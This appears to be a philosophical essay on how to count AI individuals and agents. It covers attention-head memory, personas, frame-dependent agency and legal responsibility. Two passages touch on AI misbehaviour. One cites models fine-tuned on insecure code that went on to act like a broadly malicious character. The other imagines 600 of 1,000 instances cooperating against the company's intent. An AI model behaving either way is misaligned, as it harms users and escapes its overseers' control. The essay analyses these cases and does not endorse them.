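The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs, and that the search for the interlocutor's physical location is a dead end. The search is still useful for counting interlocutors, because different answers give different numbers. A conversation that starts with one model and finishes with another contains one thread but two virtual instances.

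Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count two because of how a language model uses what came earlier in a conversation. As the model processes each word, or piece of a word, it stores two lists of numbers in each of many components called attention heads. One list, the key, indicates what kind of information is available there, and the other, the value, contains the information. At each later word, the model compares a query with all the stored keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st position draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions. Beckmann and Butlin think these links connect the parts of a conversation somewhat as memories and intentions connect the parts of a person's life. A new model can't use the old one's stored numbers, so it has to start again from the text.

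They direct this mainly against another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, who thinks that nothing lasts through a conversation. He says that successive steps are connected only by the transcript and the use of the same weights, which is too little to make one lasting individual. The 64,000 links show that much more happens between steps than passing a transcript along. But Birch could reply that the transcript and the weights together determine the stored numbers, so a company can delete those numbers overnight and compute them again in the morning. The new numbers then come from the text and do not depend directly on the previous evening's processing. If the virtual instance survives this, it survives in the same way as a replicated bank account.

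Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously counting AI individuals by persona, the character that a model adopts. When researchers trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, some of the models began to act like a broadly malicious character in unrelated conversations. If a character can be that stable, an individual might be a persona within one conversation or the same persona across many. Beckmann and Butlin leave open which of these views is right, and think that AI systems might contain more than one kind of mind.

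### Does the count depend on who is counting?

David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that agency is "frame-dependent", meaning that a system is an agent only relative to certain choices about how to describe it. They argued that each condition Barandiaran and colleagues had set for agency involves such a choice. Someone has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Someone also has to decide which variables count as causes before saying that the system is the source of what it does. Whether the system has a goal depends on which goals are allowed, because if any goal is allowed, a rock has the goal of doing whatever rocks do and achieves it.

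On this view, 2, 21 and 1 could all be correct counts of the household's AI agents. Similarly, a passenger asleep on a train is motionless relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and nobody needs to decide which is her real speed. Some answers are still wrong, because once the frame is fixed, her speed is a matter of fact, and presumably so is the number of agents.

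Barandiaran and colleagues would say that a cell sets its own boundary by building a membrane, whatever frame an observer prefers. That reply works for cells, and perhaps for a clover, but AI instances don't build boundaries this way. A software company decides how much text an instance can take in, which memories it shares with others and when it stops. Frame-dependence is therefore more plausible for AI agents than for organisms.

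Some frames still work better than others for a given purpose. A court that treats Anna and Betty as two agents when their goals are joined will fail to deter them, even if its frame is permissible. An engineer looking for the cause of a fault may do better to count each instance as an agent, while a company deciding whether to retrain its model may do better to count each set of weights as one.

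How we count AI agents would also matter if they cooperated without permission. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of one model on separate tasks, and 600 of them start working together although the company meant to keep them apart. If we count by weights, there is one agent, which both takes part and stays out, whereas counting by conversation gives 1,000 agents, 600 of which cooperate as members of a club might.

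If agents are counted by shared goal, the 600 could be one agent and the others would be counted separately, so the total would fall as more joined in. But the 600 may cooperate because it helps each with its own task, which would make them allies rather than one agent. To tell which they were, one would have to see whether they kept helping one another when it set back their own tasks. Current law doesn't treat any of them as a legal person, so courts would look for a responsible human or company. If all 1,000 belonged to one A-corp, there would be one legal person, and a fine would also reduce the resources of the 400 that stayed out. Arbel and colleagues might welcome that, since it would give the 400 a reason to stop the others next time.
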